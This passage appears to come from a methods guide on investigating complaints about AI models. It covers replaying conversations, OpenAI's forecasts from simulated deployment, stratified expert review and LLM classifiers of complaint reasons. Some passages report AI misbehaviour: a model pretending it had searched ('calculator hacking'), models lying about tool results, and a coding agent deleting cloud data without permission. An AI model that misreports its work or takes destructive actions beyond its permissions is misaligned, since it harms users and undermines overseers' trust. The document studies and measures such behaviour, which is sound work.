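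Some published results suggest that this bias can be small. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares the versions released in August with GPT-5.5 Instant on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. One of these versions, Sol, had an error rate roughly 60% lower. If some of those users had been talking to GPT-5.5 Instant, the selection of conversations would favour Sol. But Sol's error rate was also roughly 60% lower on a representative set of fact-heavy conversations, so the selection probably explains little of the improvement.

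### Cases that every model fails

In the invented set, both models fail on 125 of the 200 complaints. Some of these requests may be impossible, such as a chart of March sales from a spreadsheet that ends in February. Others may be too vague for anyone to answer well. But the models may also share a weakness, especially if their developers trained them on similar data.

Investigators can ask an expert to do the task with the same material. If the expert succeeds, the task was possible and the request was clear enough for a person. Investigators can also rewrite the request more clearly and replay it. If both models then succeed, the wording contributed to the failure, though a better assistant might have asked what the user meant. Repeated failure can also happen by chance. A model that succeeds on a request 15% of the time has a 44% chance of failing five replays in a row.

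Like the attributable share, the result applies only to the alternative model that the investigators chose. A newer model's success shows that better answers were possible, but not that anything had gotten worse.

### OpenAI's forecasts before release

OpenAI replays ordinary conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. A language model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about a tool's results. After the release, the researchers checked some of the forecasts by applying the same tests to real conversations with the new model.

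OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Over three releases, replay correctly predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts, was right in 7 of the 13. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, and across all 27 cases the gap was smaller, with replay right 20 times and the older test 16.

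For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its final replay forecasts after the release but before looking at the production results. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. They did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so replay seems most useful when a new model behaves very differently.

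The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as though it has searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, a large gap between the replayed and actual rates had to come mainly from the replay setup. This gap explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect they generated the answers with different software from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this.

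A company replaying complaints can run the same check. It takes a random sample of conversations, replays them on the original model, and asks judges to assess the logged and replayed answers mixed together. If the replayed answers fail more often, something is probably missing from the replay setup. The sample has to be random because the logged answers in complaints have already failed.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replayed the same production data on the new model and on GPT-5.5 and compared the results. Faults in the setup cancel out if they affect both models equally, but not if, say, a broken search tool harms the model that searches more. From the comparison, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. It used a 10% significance level for each category without correcting for the number of categories, so with ten categories it could expect about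 one false alarm.

OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its replay software since making them. To avoid this, a company could keep the old software until the production results arrive, or rerun the forecast with the new software before looking at those results.

Some evidence also comes from coding agents. OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol more often took serious actions that users would probably object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. Monitoring of Sol's actual use inside the company showed a similar increase. Some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of Sol, so the replay wasn't purely a forecast. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a later replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many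 serious warnings as Sol.

None of these studies forecasts complaints, which are harder to predict because they also depend on the user.

### Later messages and simulated users

The user's later messages are replies to the old answer, so investigators can't reuse them. If the original model left out axis labels and the analyst wrote "add the labels", that message would make no sense after a chart that already had them. Most replays therefore test only one answer. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found that it didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. It may still help with complaints, since frustration can build up over a conversation.

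Errors in earlier answers can also affect the replay. Suppose the original model misread the analyst's spreadsheet in its first answer and she complained about its third. If the investigators cut the conversation just before the third answer, the alternative model has to continue from that mistake. Cutting before the first answer avoids this, but then someone has to play the analyst for the rest of the conversation.

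A language model can play the user, but it may not behave like a real one. In August, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about self-harm, and 90.1% of its answers were acceptable, compared with 96.7% for the latest version of GPT-5.5 Instant. Experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable answers, and OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity. Both results could be right, because OpenAI had designed the simulated users to be difficult, and Sol may do worse only in conversations that are too rare to show up in a live experiment. The simulation is still a reason to look for harm, but it's a poor basis for predicting the complaint rate.

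### Tools and files that have changed

A search that an assistant ran in April may return different pages in June. An agent that edits files needs the files as they were, and running it on live systems could delete data or send an email twice. Investigators can return the saved result if the alternative model makes exactly the same tool call as the original, but they have no saved result for a different call.

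Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of online services. Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A score of 50% would be no better than chance. In the later test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 42%.

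A realistic simulated result can still be wrong. If the simulator makes up a plausible sales figure, the alternative model may build a good chart of false data. The original session is also less useful to the simulator when the alternative model takes a different approach, so the simulation is likely to be most accurate for models that act like the original. This could unfairly penalize a model that solves the problem in a new way.

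### Judges, users and CursorBench

Judges may accept answers that users would reject. One way to measure this is to include the original disputed answers in the shuffled pile. If judges approve 10% of them, even though each one drew a complaint, then some of the original model's 15% success rate on replay would be due to lenient judging instead of luck. Comparing the two models removes this effect if judges are equally lenient towards both, but it wouldn't remove a preference for, say, the longer answers that one of them writes.

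The best test of replay is whether its results match what happens with live users. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes how Cursor, a code-editor company, checks this. Cursor builds its test suite, CursorBench, from its own engineers' sessions. Software traces finished code back to the request that produced it, so each task has a request and a known solution. AI agents grade new models' attempts, and Cursor refreshes the tasks every few months.

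Cursor also runs experiments on live users, because some answers look correct to a grader but feel worse to developers. Jain says CursorBench rankings match these live results more closely than public benchmarks do. That is encouraging, but it's Cursor's own account, and the match appears only in a chart, without a correlation or error margin in the text.

The choice of tasks also limits what we can conclude about complaints from the result. CursorBench uses requests that led to code an engineer kept, so it probably leaves out many of the requests where the agent failed completely. Cursor's engineers may also ask for different things than its customers do. Because the tasks change, a model's score can change even if the model stays the same. Cursor made the problems harder in May 2026 and advises comparing scores only within one version of the suite.

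### Privacy

Companies can't replay every complaint. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, business accounts and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. The analyst's complaint about her chart would therefore be missing if she had uploaded a spreadsheet. If an update breaks the handling of attachments, the replayed sample might show no problem while complaints rise. Removing personal details can also change a task, such as wording a letter to a named official.

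Outside researchers usually have no access to private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were surprisingly good given that the conversations were two to three years old. But for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, so the sample contained few of the long working sessions in which an agent can go wrong.

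## Expert re-review of a sample of complaints

A replay can show that another model would have done better, but not what went wrong the first time. Someone who knows the subject has to read the conversation to find that out. The assistant in the running example received 3,150 complaints in April. If two reviewers each spent ten minutes on every complaint, they would need 1,050 hours in total. A sample of 300 would take them 100 hours and still give a fair picture of the month.

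### The procedure

The company first defines the population, for example every complaint in the April log. It then divides this list into strata, which are non-overlapping groups that together cover the whole list. Sensible ways to divide the complaints include by difficulty and by form, since a thumbs-down and a written report may have different causes. A computer then picks complaints at random within each stratum.

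Reviewers shouldn't know which version of the assistant answered, and ideally they should judge the answer before they learn that the user disliked it. But they have to read the complaint to explain it, so the review form can have two steps. The reviewer first reads the conversation up to and including the disputed answer and records any faults. The form then locks that verdict and reveals the thumbs-down or follow-up message, and the reviewer records what the user seems to have objected to.

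Two reviewers judge each case without seeing each other's answers, and a third decides where they disagree. The company should keep the original verdicts, because agreement reached after discussion doesn't show how reliable the reviewers are. Finally, the company weights the results to represent all 3,150 complaints.

A review of April complaints alone can't show whether version B introduced new faults. The company also needs a sample from March, shuffled together with the April sample as it would be for difficulty labels.

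### Categories of cause

These seven categories cover most complaints about an assistant.

| Category | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The model had what it needed and still answered badly | It adds up a column wrongly |
| Surrounding software | A tool, hidden instruction, setting or server spoiled the answer | The upload tool drops the last 20 rows of a spreadsheet |
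| Unclear request | A competent person would have had to ask what the user meant | "Make it like the other one" |
| Impossible request | Nobody could have done it with the material available | Summarise an attachment that the user forgot to attach |
| Correct but unwelcome answer | The answer was right and the user disliked it | The user's essay is over the word limit |
| Outside event | Something outside the conversation prompted the complaint | The user is angry about a price rise |
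| Cannot tell | The record doesn't settle the matter | A thumbs-down on an answer that looks fine |

Reviewers should tick every category that applies. For the axis labels that the new model dropped under the new prompt, both "model error" and "surrounding software" are reasonable. The shares can add up to more than 100%, so the company should report each one separately. Because reviewers are judging fault, the share of model errors isn't the attributable share.

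Reviewers will probably undercount complaints prompted by outside events, because an event such as a rival's launch rarely shows up in the conversation. They also can't see that a user would have accepted the same answer a few months earlier. When users complain about a flaw they used to tolerate, reviewers may tick "model error" or "cannot tell". If they find model errors in 24% of complaints and can't tell in another 10%, the share with model errors is best reported as a range from 24% to 34%.

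### Dividing the sample between strata

Suppose stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ of the $N$ complaints, and reviewers find model errors in a share $\hat p_h$ of the $n_h$ they read. The stratified estimate for all complaints, and its approximate standard error, are

$$\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\sum_h \left(\frac{N_h}{N}\right)^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}$$

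The factor $1 - n_h/N_h$ shrinks the error as the sample approaches the whole stratum, since there is less left to be wrong about.

Neyman allocation, which takes its name from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides a fixed number of reviews so as to make this standard error as small as possible:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_k N_k S_k}, \qquad S_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

A stratum gets more reviews if it is large or its cases vary a lot. Reviewers learn little from another case in a stratum where nearly every complaint has the same cause. The company has to estimate the shares $p_h$ beforehand, perhaps from a small pilot. Here it expects model errors in half of the complaints about easy requests and a fifth of those about hard ones.

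| April complaints (invented figures) | $N_h$ | Expected share | $S_h$ | $N_h S_h$ | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 450 | 50% | 0.50 | 225 | 52 |
| Hard requests | 2,700 | 20% | 0.40 | 1,080 | 248 |

If the reviewers find exactly those shares, the estimate is

$$\frac{450 \times 50\% + 2{,}700 \times 20\%}{3{,}150} = 24.3\%$$

That is about 765 complaints, with a 95% confidence interval of 19.8% to 28.7%. If the guesses were wrong, the weighted estimate would still be right on average, and only the interval would be wider than necessary.

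The formula barely reduces the standard error here, to 2.27 percentage points from 2.28 with a sample divided in proportion to the size of the strata, or from 2.35 with no strata at all. Stratifying is more useful for controlling how much the company learns about each group. With only 52 easy cases, the share of model errors on easy requests could be anywhere from 37% to 63%. Reading 150 cases of each kind narrows that range to about 43% to 57%, but raises the standard error of the overall estimate to 2.76 points.

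An even split also makes it essential to weight the results. Reviewers would find about 75 model errors among the easy cases and 30 among the hard ones, or 35% of the 300 complaints they read, but the weighted estimate is still 24.3%.

### Oversampling rare and severe complaints

Suppose 30 of the 3,150 complaints concern something severe, such as deleted files or a dangerous drug dose. A simple random sample of 300 would contain about three of them on average, with a 1 in 20 chance of containing none. The company can instead read all 30, along with 270 of the other 3,120.

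Each severe complaint then stands only for itself, while each of the others stands for $3{,}120/270 \approx 11.6$. If reviewers find model errors in 24 of the severe cases and 64 of the rest, the raw share is 88 out of 300, or 29.3%. The weighted share is

$$\frac{24 \times 1 + 64 \times 11.6}{3{,}150} \approx 24.2\%$$

Oversampling one group leaves fewer reviews for the others, so each of those reviews carries more weight. If the company reviewed only ten complaints from a stratum of 1,000, each would represent 100, and one mistaken verdict would move the overall share by three percentage points.

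### A worked case from Texas crash reports

No US state's crash database records whether anyone involved was pregnant, though police officers sometimes mention pregnancy in their written reports. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, searched about five million Texas reports for words connected with pregnancy. The search flagged 6,840, many of them wrongly, because officers also write about drivers "expecting" traffic to stop. A program then estimated the probability that each flagged report described a pregnant person in the crash. To measure the program's errors, people read a sample stratified by this probability.

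| Program's probability | Reports | Reports drawn | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.30 | 1,467 | 25 | 58.7 |
| 0.30 to 0.95 | 292 | 60 | 4.9 |
| Above 0.95 | 5,081 | 100 | 50.8 |

The program was most likely to be wrong where it was unsure, so the team sampled a fifth of the middle group and about 2% of the other two. Readers saw the reports in shuffled order and saw the program's answer only after committing to their own.

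They found 147 reports that described a pregnancy, and the program had missed one of them, an unweighted miss rate of 0.7%. The missed report came from the middle group and counts for about five reports, while most of the reports the program got right count for about 51 each. The weighted miss rate is about 5 in 5,310, or 0.09%, so the unweighted rate overstates the program's miss rate by a factor of about seven.

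The weights can't make up for a small number of cases, though. Readers found only 27 reports without a pregnancy, and the program got them all right. The study reports a specificity of 1.000, with a 95% interval from 1.000 to 1.000, because resampling 27 correct answers never produces a wrong one. A program that wrongly flagged 10% of such reports would still get 27 in a row right about 6% of the time. Rafe and Das allow for this problem when they estimate the total number of crashes. A company whose reviewers find no dangerous answers in a small sample should make the same allowance.

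Readers couldn't settle eleven of the 185 reports. The weighted totals imply that all eleven came from the middle group, where mistakes are most likely, so leaving them out probably makes the program look better than it is. Counting every unsettled report against it would raise the miss rate to 0.3% at most and the false alarm rate to 2.9%. The same check is useful for complaints with "cannot tell" verdicts.

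### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers can agree often just because most complaints have the same answer. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two people would reach by guessing at their own usual rates:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose each reviewer finds model errors in 75 of 300 complaints, and they agree on 240 of the 300. Guessing at those rates would give $0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 62.5\%$ agreement, so kappa is $(0.80 - 0.625)/0.375 \approx 0.47$. The second reviewer agrees on only 45 of the 75 complaints that the first calls model errors.

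Raw agreement is even more misleading when a category is rare. If two reviewers each mark six of 300 answers as dangerous and have two of those answers in common, they agree on 97% of the answers, but kappa is only 0.32.

In the crash study, kappa was 0.944 for the 212 reports on which both readers gave a definite answer. But the readers were judging whether an officer had written that somebody was pregnant, which is easy. Judging why a user complained is more like judging whether better care would have saved a patient, which doctors have been trying to do for decades.

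### Medical record review

According to NHS England's *Preventable Incidents, Survival and Mortality* (2021), researchers developed medical record review in California in the mid-1970s to find out how often healthcare harms patients, as part of an investigation into what no-fault insurance for hospitals would cost. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine used two later reviews of this kind to estimate that medical errors kill between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* objected that the original studies hadn't defined a preventable event or formally tested how reliably doctors recognise one.

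Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer ran such a test in 2001. Fourteen specialists in internal medicine wrote 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001) and KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* summarise the results.

| Judgement about the patients who died | Share |
|---|---|
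| Death at least possibly preventable by optimal care | 22.7% |
| Death probably or definitely preventable | 6% |
| Would have left hospital alive with optimal care | 6% |
| Would have lived three months or more in good cognitive health | 0.5% |

The first figure is 45 times the last, though both come from the same reviewers and the same deaths. Some of the difference comes from the question reviewers were asked, since many of these patients were already very ill, and some from the statistics, since the last figure also adjusts for variation among reviewers and for the few who gave very high ratings.

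That adjustment matters because in almost every case where one reviewer blamed an error, most of the others disagreed, according to KFF Health News. If a company counts a fault whenever one reviewer sees it, a rare fault will look far more common than it is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 complaints involve a dangerous answer, and a reviewer spots 16 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, or 49. The reviewer would count 65 dangerous answers, more than three times the true number.

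*The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) cites published estimates that 6% to 27% of hospital deaths were preventable. Hospitals differ, but reviewers are so inconsistent that it is hard to know how much of the range reflects differences in care.

A reply to Hayward and Hofer in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) argues that the 0.5% figure is irrelevant for safety, because people analyse accidents to prevent future injuries, however long a particular patient would have lived. That is right for a hospital looking for faults to fix, but the Institute of Medicine was counting deaths, so whether the patient would have survived matters. An AI company likewise has to decide whether it is looking for faults to fix or counting the complaints that a better answer would have prevented.

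Later studies also found low reliability, which here means the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, found values of 0.27 and 0.23 for a single review, in line with almost all earlier work. Averaging several reviewers helps. If one review has reliability $R$, the average of $k$ reviews has

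$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

With $R = 0.25$, two reviewers reach a reliability of 0.40, and reaching 0.80 takes twelve, which is impractical for each complaint. A company estimating a monthly share should spend any extra money on reviewing more complaints, since random disagreements average out across cases, but it shouldn't rely much on the verdict on a single complaint.

Abel and Lyratzopoulos (*Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, 2015) made a similar objection to a British government plan to rank hospitals using reviews of 2,000 deaths a year. They questioned whether reviewers can tell that any one death was avoidable. Small samples make rankings even less reliable. If a company divided its 300 reviews among 20 product teams, with 15 reviews each, each team's share of model errors would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage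 points.

Reviewers can still disagree after training. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, a large English study, reports only moderate reliability with two reviewers, despite training, a standard form and access to expert advice. It also found no significant association between the share of a hospital's deaths that were avoidable and its death rate adjusted for patient mix, and suggests that weaknesses in both measures may explain this. An AI company could likewise find no clear link between its review results and its adjusted complaint rates.

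Reviewers answer simpler questions more reliably. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee reviewed the same records twice. The reliability of its verdicts was good on whether care had caused harm, but only fair on whether anyone could have prevented the harm. A form for reviewing complaints should therefore ask whether the answer contains a fault before asking what caused it.

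Knowing that a patient died can bias medical reviewers through hindsight, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after it has happened. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that a user was furious may treat an ambiguous sentence in the assistant's response as an obvious mistake. The company can measure this effect by showing the complaint to a random half of its reviewers from the start and comparing how many faults each half finds.

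### The Chirpy Cardinal study

In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) reviewed conversations with Chirpy Cardinal, a Stanford chatbot that Alexa customers could talk to from December 2019 to June 2020. The part they studied ran on a version of GPT-2 that is far weaker than any current assistant, so its error rates are out of date. The study is still a useful example of how to carry out a review and what can go wrong.

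The researchers drew 100 exchanges at random and another 100 for each of eight kinds of dissatisfaction. They had to oversample because some kinds were very rare. Users complained about repetition in an estimated 0.03% of exchanges, so a random sample would have needed more than 300,000 exchanges to include 100 such complaints. One expert judged each of the chatbot's messages without seeing the user's reply. For privacy reasons, only members of the team behind the chatbot could read the conversations, so the reviewers were judging their own team's work.

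In the random sample of 100 exchanges, the user's message was unclear in 22, for reasons such as background noise and faulty speech recognition. The chatbot made at least one error in 53. See and Manning call unclear messages a major source of errors, and the chatbot was significantly more likely to make things up or reply confusingly after an unclear message.

However, the chatbot also made errors in 32 of the 69 exchanges (46%) where the user was clear and hadn't already expressed dissatisfaction. It made errors in 21 of the other 31 (68%). If that rate had also been 46%, the number of exchanges with errors would have fallen by about seven, from 53, so most of the chatbot's errors can't be attributed to the user.

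A second reviewer judged 122 of the exchanges. The two reviewers' agreement on whether the chatbot had made any error was 0.45 by Scott's pi, a measure closely related to kappa. It was 0.68 when both thought the user had been clear but only 0.08 when at least one didn't, even though they agreed fairly well (0.70) on which messages were unclear. A company should expect similarly low agreement on vague requests and treat "model error" verdicts on them with suspicion.

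The expert also lacked some of what the user knew. In 28% of the complaints about repetition, the expert found no error. See and Manning suggest that the chatbot may have repeated something it said outside the excerpt, or that the user had heard it from a different Alexa chatbot. Similarly, an expert who reviews the analyst's chart may not know that the analyst asked for a source line the day before, or that her manager rejects any chart without one.

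Users' own reports can sometimes supplement an expert's review. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026), which tests how well a user's next message reveals dissatisfaction, relies on users' reports of how they felt instead of an outsider's reading. Users know best whether an answer disappointed them and why, but they are poor judges of whether a tax calculation was right, so their reports cannot replace the expert's review.

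### Errors that drew no complaint

Of the 53 exchanges in which Chirpy Cardinal made an error, only eight led the user to express dissatisfaction in the next message, so a review of complaints alone would have missed the other 45. Some users responded to errors by explaining to the chatbot how the world works.

In the running example, 96,850 of April's conversations drew no complaint. If 3% of them contained a model error, the review of complaints would have missed about 2,900 errors, nearly four times the 765 it found. Version B could draw fewer complaints about its errors while making more errors that users don't notice.

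The company can check by treating these conversations as another stratum. If reviewers read 300 of them and find nine errors, the share is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 5.6%. That means 1,300 to 5,400 conversations with errors, a range so wide that a useful comparison between versions would need a much larger sample.

Rafe and Das did something similar with the crash reports that their word search hadn't flagged. Their program screened about half a million of these reports and picked out 45. People read 42 of those and confirmed 14, which implies that the search had missed about 148 cases across Texas. This was feasible because a program did most of the screening. However, the program couldn't find pregnancies that officers never wrote down, which Rafe and Das estimate were about 97% of pregnancies among drivers in reported crashes.

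Mixing in conversations without complaints also makes the rest of the review fairer, because reviewers can no longer assume that every answer they read upset somebody.

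## Classifying the reasons for complaints with a language model

Experts in the running example could read only 300 of April's 3,150 complaints, but a language model can label all of them cheaply. A reason classifier is a program that assigns each complaint to a category of cause. It usually detects dissatisfaction first, then extracts the evidence, picks a reason from a list, and tallies the reasons.

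Suppose the analyst uploads a spreadsheet of 200 orders and asks for the total. The assistant answers $412,000. She replies, "That's wrong, it's $468,000. Did you even read the whole file?"

The detection step flags her reply as dissatisfied. The extraction step copies her words and the disputed figure so that a person can check the label later. The classifier then assigns one of the categories that human reviewers use. It chooses "model error" because a wrong total looks like bad arithmetic, and the month's count of model errors goes up by one.

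An engineer now adds the log of what the assistant's tools did. The upload tool passed on only 180 of the 200 rows, and those rows add up to exactly $412,000.

| What the classifier receives (invented example) | Label |
|---|---|
| The conversation | Model error |
| The conversation and the tool log | Surrounding software |
| The same, but the log contains a warning that the file was cut short | Both, because the model ignored the warning |

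The analyst's message is the same in all three rows. She couldn't have mentioned the missing rows because she didn't know about them.

### Detecting dissatisfaction from text

A model's measured accuracy at detecting dissatisfaction depends on who supplies the correct answers. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) used a language model to score users' satisfaction and reports that manual reviews agreed with the scores in over 87% of cases. But the reviewers read the same conversations as the model, so both would miss a user who hid her annoyance.

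*Beyond Fluent Responses* instead uses users' own reports of dissatisfaction. Its English data contain 824 messages from 107 ChatGPT conversations, and 147 of the messages (17.8%) immediately followed an answer that the user had marked as dissatisfying. Programs ranked the messages by how likely they were to be among the 147. Each program's score is the share of its flagged messages that are correct, averaged as it flags more of the 147. A random ranking would score about 17.8%.

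Given only the user's message, a small model trained on part of the data scored highest, at 33.1%. GPT-5.1, which had no such training, scored about 26%. The small model scored almost as high (32.0%) when given only the assistant's answer. When GPT-5.1 was given both the answer and the user's message, its score fell to about 20%, possibly because it misclassified ordinary changes of topic as annoyance.

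These results are poor, though the labels are also imperfect. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations for *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* by paying people to submit recent chats and mark the answers that had disappointed them. Any answer a user didn't mark counts as satisfactory, so some of the programs' false alarms may be answers that did annoy the user.

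The clues also differ between languages. In English, comparing a message with the user's previous one raised one method's score from 20.0% to 32.8%. The same comparison helped little in Polish and slightly lowered the score in Japanese. One Polish user repeated a request almost word for word out of dissatisfaction, and the program missed it. A Japanese user corrected the assistant about a TV show but hadn't marked its answer as dissatisfying. The Polish data contain only 20 messages from dissatisfied users, so the pattern is uncertain. But if a detector works worse in Polish, an influx of Polish users could change the measured complaint rate even if satisfaction stayed the same.

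Sarcasm also causes errors. The labelling rules that Nam and colleagues used for developers' messages list "Great!" as a sign of satisfaction, so a program that applied them literally would count "Great, another chart with no labels" as praise. The rules also treat an apology in the assistant's next answer as a sign that the user had complained. This rule would distort comparisons between versions, because if version B apologises less than version A, the program will count fewer complaints even if users write the same things.

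With voice assistants, a transcript leaves out the user's tone. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) cites earlier research in which tone gave information about users' satisfaction that their words did not.

### The reasons users keep to themselves

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,058 paid participants to write private notes while they chatted with one of 20 models, explaining why they sent each message and how they felt about each answer. A language model then sorted the reactions into five types.

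| Reaction | Share |
|---|---|
| Approval | 72.2% |
| Dissatisfied with the relevance of the content | 11.9% |
| Dissatisfied with the presentation | 6.4% |
| Dissatisfied with the scope | 6.1% |
| Partly satisfied | 3.4% |

The notes contained 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages from the same conversations. One participant preparing for a conference trip thought the assistant's checklist was generic and ignored the conference, but their next message just asked for a structured breakdown. A classifier given that message would probably label it a formatting complaint.

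Jin and colleagues also had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 guess the reactions from the conversation, including the user's next message if there was one. The guesses averaged 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap with the participant's real note and 3 means partial overlap. Another language model did the scoring, so the exact figure doesn't mean much. Writing notes may also have made participants more critical than usual. Still, the result suggests that even strong models often get a user's reason wrong.

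Correctly guessing a participant's reason for complaining wouldn't reveal the cause of the problem, because the participant can report that an answer was off-topic or badly presented, but not whether a hidden instruction made it so.

### Choosing the categories

In the older approach, researchers write the list of reasons by hand. Kim and colleagues (2024) read 59 papers on the limitations of language models, noted 19 kinds of dissatisfaction and grouped them into seven categories. Users then picked the categories that fitted their complaints. Failure to understand the user's intent made up 32% of the picks, lack of depth or originality 21%, format and attitude 20%, and inaccuracy 16%.

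The categories overlap by design. A disappointing tone belongs under both intent and format, and flattery belongs under both accuracy and format. The researchers overruled users' choices in 11 cases where another category seemed to fit better. They left out complaints about error messages, so the results couldn't show how often a server had failed.

Another system from 2024, AsTrix, sorted failures of Samsung's phone assistant. *Exploring User Dissatisfaction*, by Mahato, Kumar and colleagues, describes how language experts read roughly 8,750 requests and identified five main problems: misheard speech, requests with several commands, two kinds of misrouting, and network or server faults. Unlike Kim's categories, most of these correspond to a part of the system. Such categories are easier to define for an assistant that passes each request through separate components than for a modern chatbot,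 which does much of this work inside one model.

A language model can also come up with the categories itself. *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) collected 776 ten-minute spoken conversations with seven voice assistants, and 741 participants left comments. GPT-5.2 picked out 621 comments that expressed dissatisfaction or suggested improvements, and summarised each one. It then read all the summaries in a single prompt, created 25 categories and assigned each summary to one or more of them. The ten most common categories were as follows.

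| Category | Comments | Share of 621 |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic or unnatural speech | 266 | 42.8% |
| Failure to carry out the task | 147 | 23.7% |
| Slow responses | 143 | 23.0% |
| Stilted conversation | 117 | 18.8% |
| Answers too long | 107 | 17.2% |
| Unhelpful approach | 95 | 15.3% |
| Misunderstood intent | 82 | 13.2% |
| Looping, stalling or not responding | 70 | 11.3% |
| Audio glitches | 68 | 11.0% |
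| Not proactive enough | 57 | 9.2% |

The other fifteen reasons range from poor speech recognition (8.7%) to unintended or premature actions (0.6%). The total of 621 is a poor measure of how often people complain in normal use, because participants had to explain their ratings and were instructed to be critical. The description of the three steps does not mention people checking the labels.

This method can find problems that nobody thought to put on a list. But if a company runs it separately on complaints from March and April, it may get two different lists. The company should settle on one list and then use it to label the complaints from both months.

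### Symptoms and causes

Nearly all of these categories describe what the user noticed. "Answers too long" could mean that the model is wordy, that the hidden instructions ask for detail, or that users have started asking quick questions on their phones. Each cause needs a different fix, though the third might not need one at all.

For example, in the experiment by Gan and colleagues, the software that connected users to the assistants waited for two seconds of silence before treating a user's turn as finished, whichever model was answering. Some of the 143 complaints about slowness may therefore concern a setting that the researchers chose. Similarly, five of the seven assistants used the same separate text-to-speech program, so the language model may have had little to do with their robotic voices.

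Counts of symptoms are more useful when something else narrows down the cause. The researchers randomly assigned participants to assistants and gave the models consistent instructions. Among dissatisfied comments about Qwen3-Omni, 27.1% mentioned long answers, compared with 17.2% overall. This suggests that the model is the cause, although these are shares of dissatisfied comments, not of all conversations.

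Many comments had more than one label, so adding up label counts can overstate how many comments a group of reasons covers. The 621 comments received 1,536 labels, or about 2.5 each. Of these comments, 352 (57%) were labeled with robotic speech, stilted conversation or long answers. Adding the counts for these three labels gives 490, or 79% of 621, because many comments had more than one of them.

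AsTrix avoided double counting by giving each case only one label. It checked for misheard speech first and server faults last, and stopped at the first match. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant hears "ringer" as "linker" and can't help. The user tries again, and the assistant gets the word right but replies, "I ran into a problem." AsTrix labels this case as misheard speech. The second failure must have had some other cause, which the single label doesn't record.

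### Inferring causes from execution logs

All the classifiers described so far work from what people said or wrote. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) also uses the full record of an AI agent's run, including its reasoning, tool calls and the documents it retrieved.

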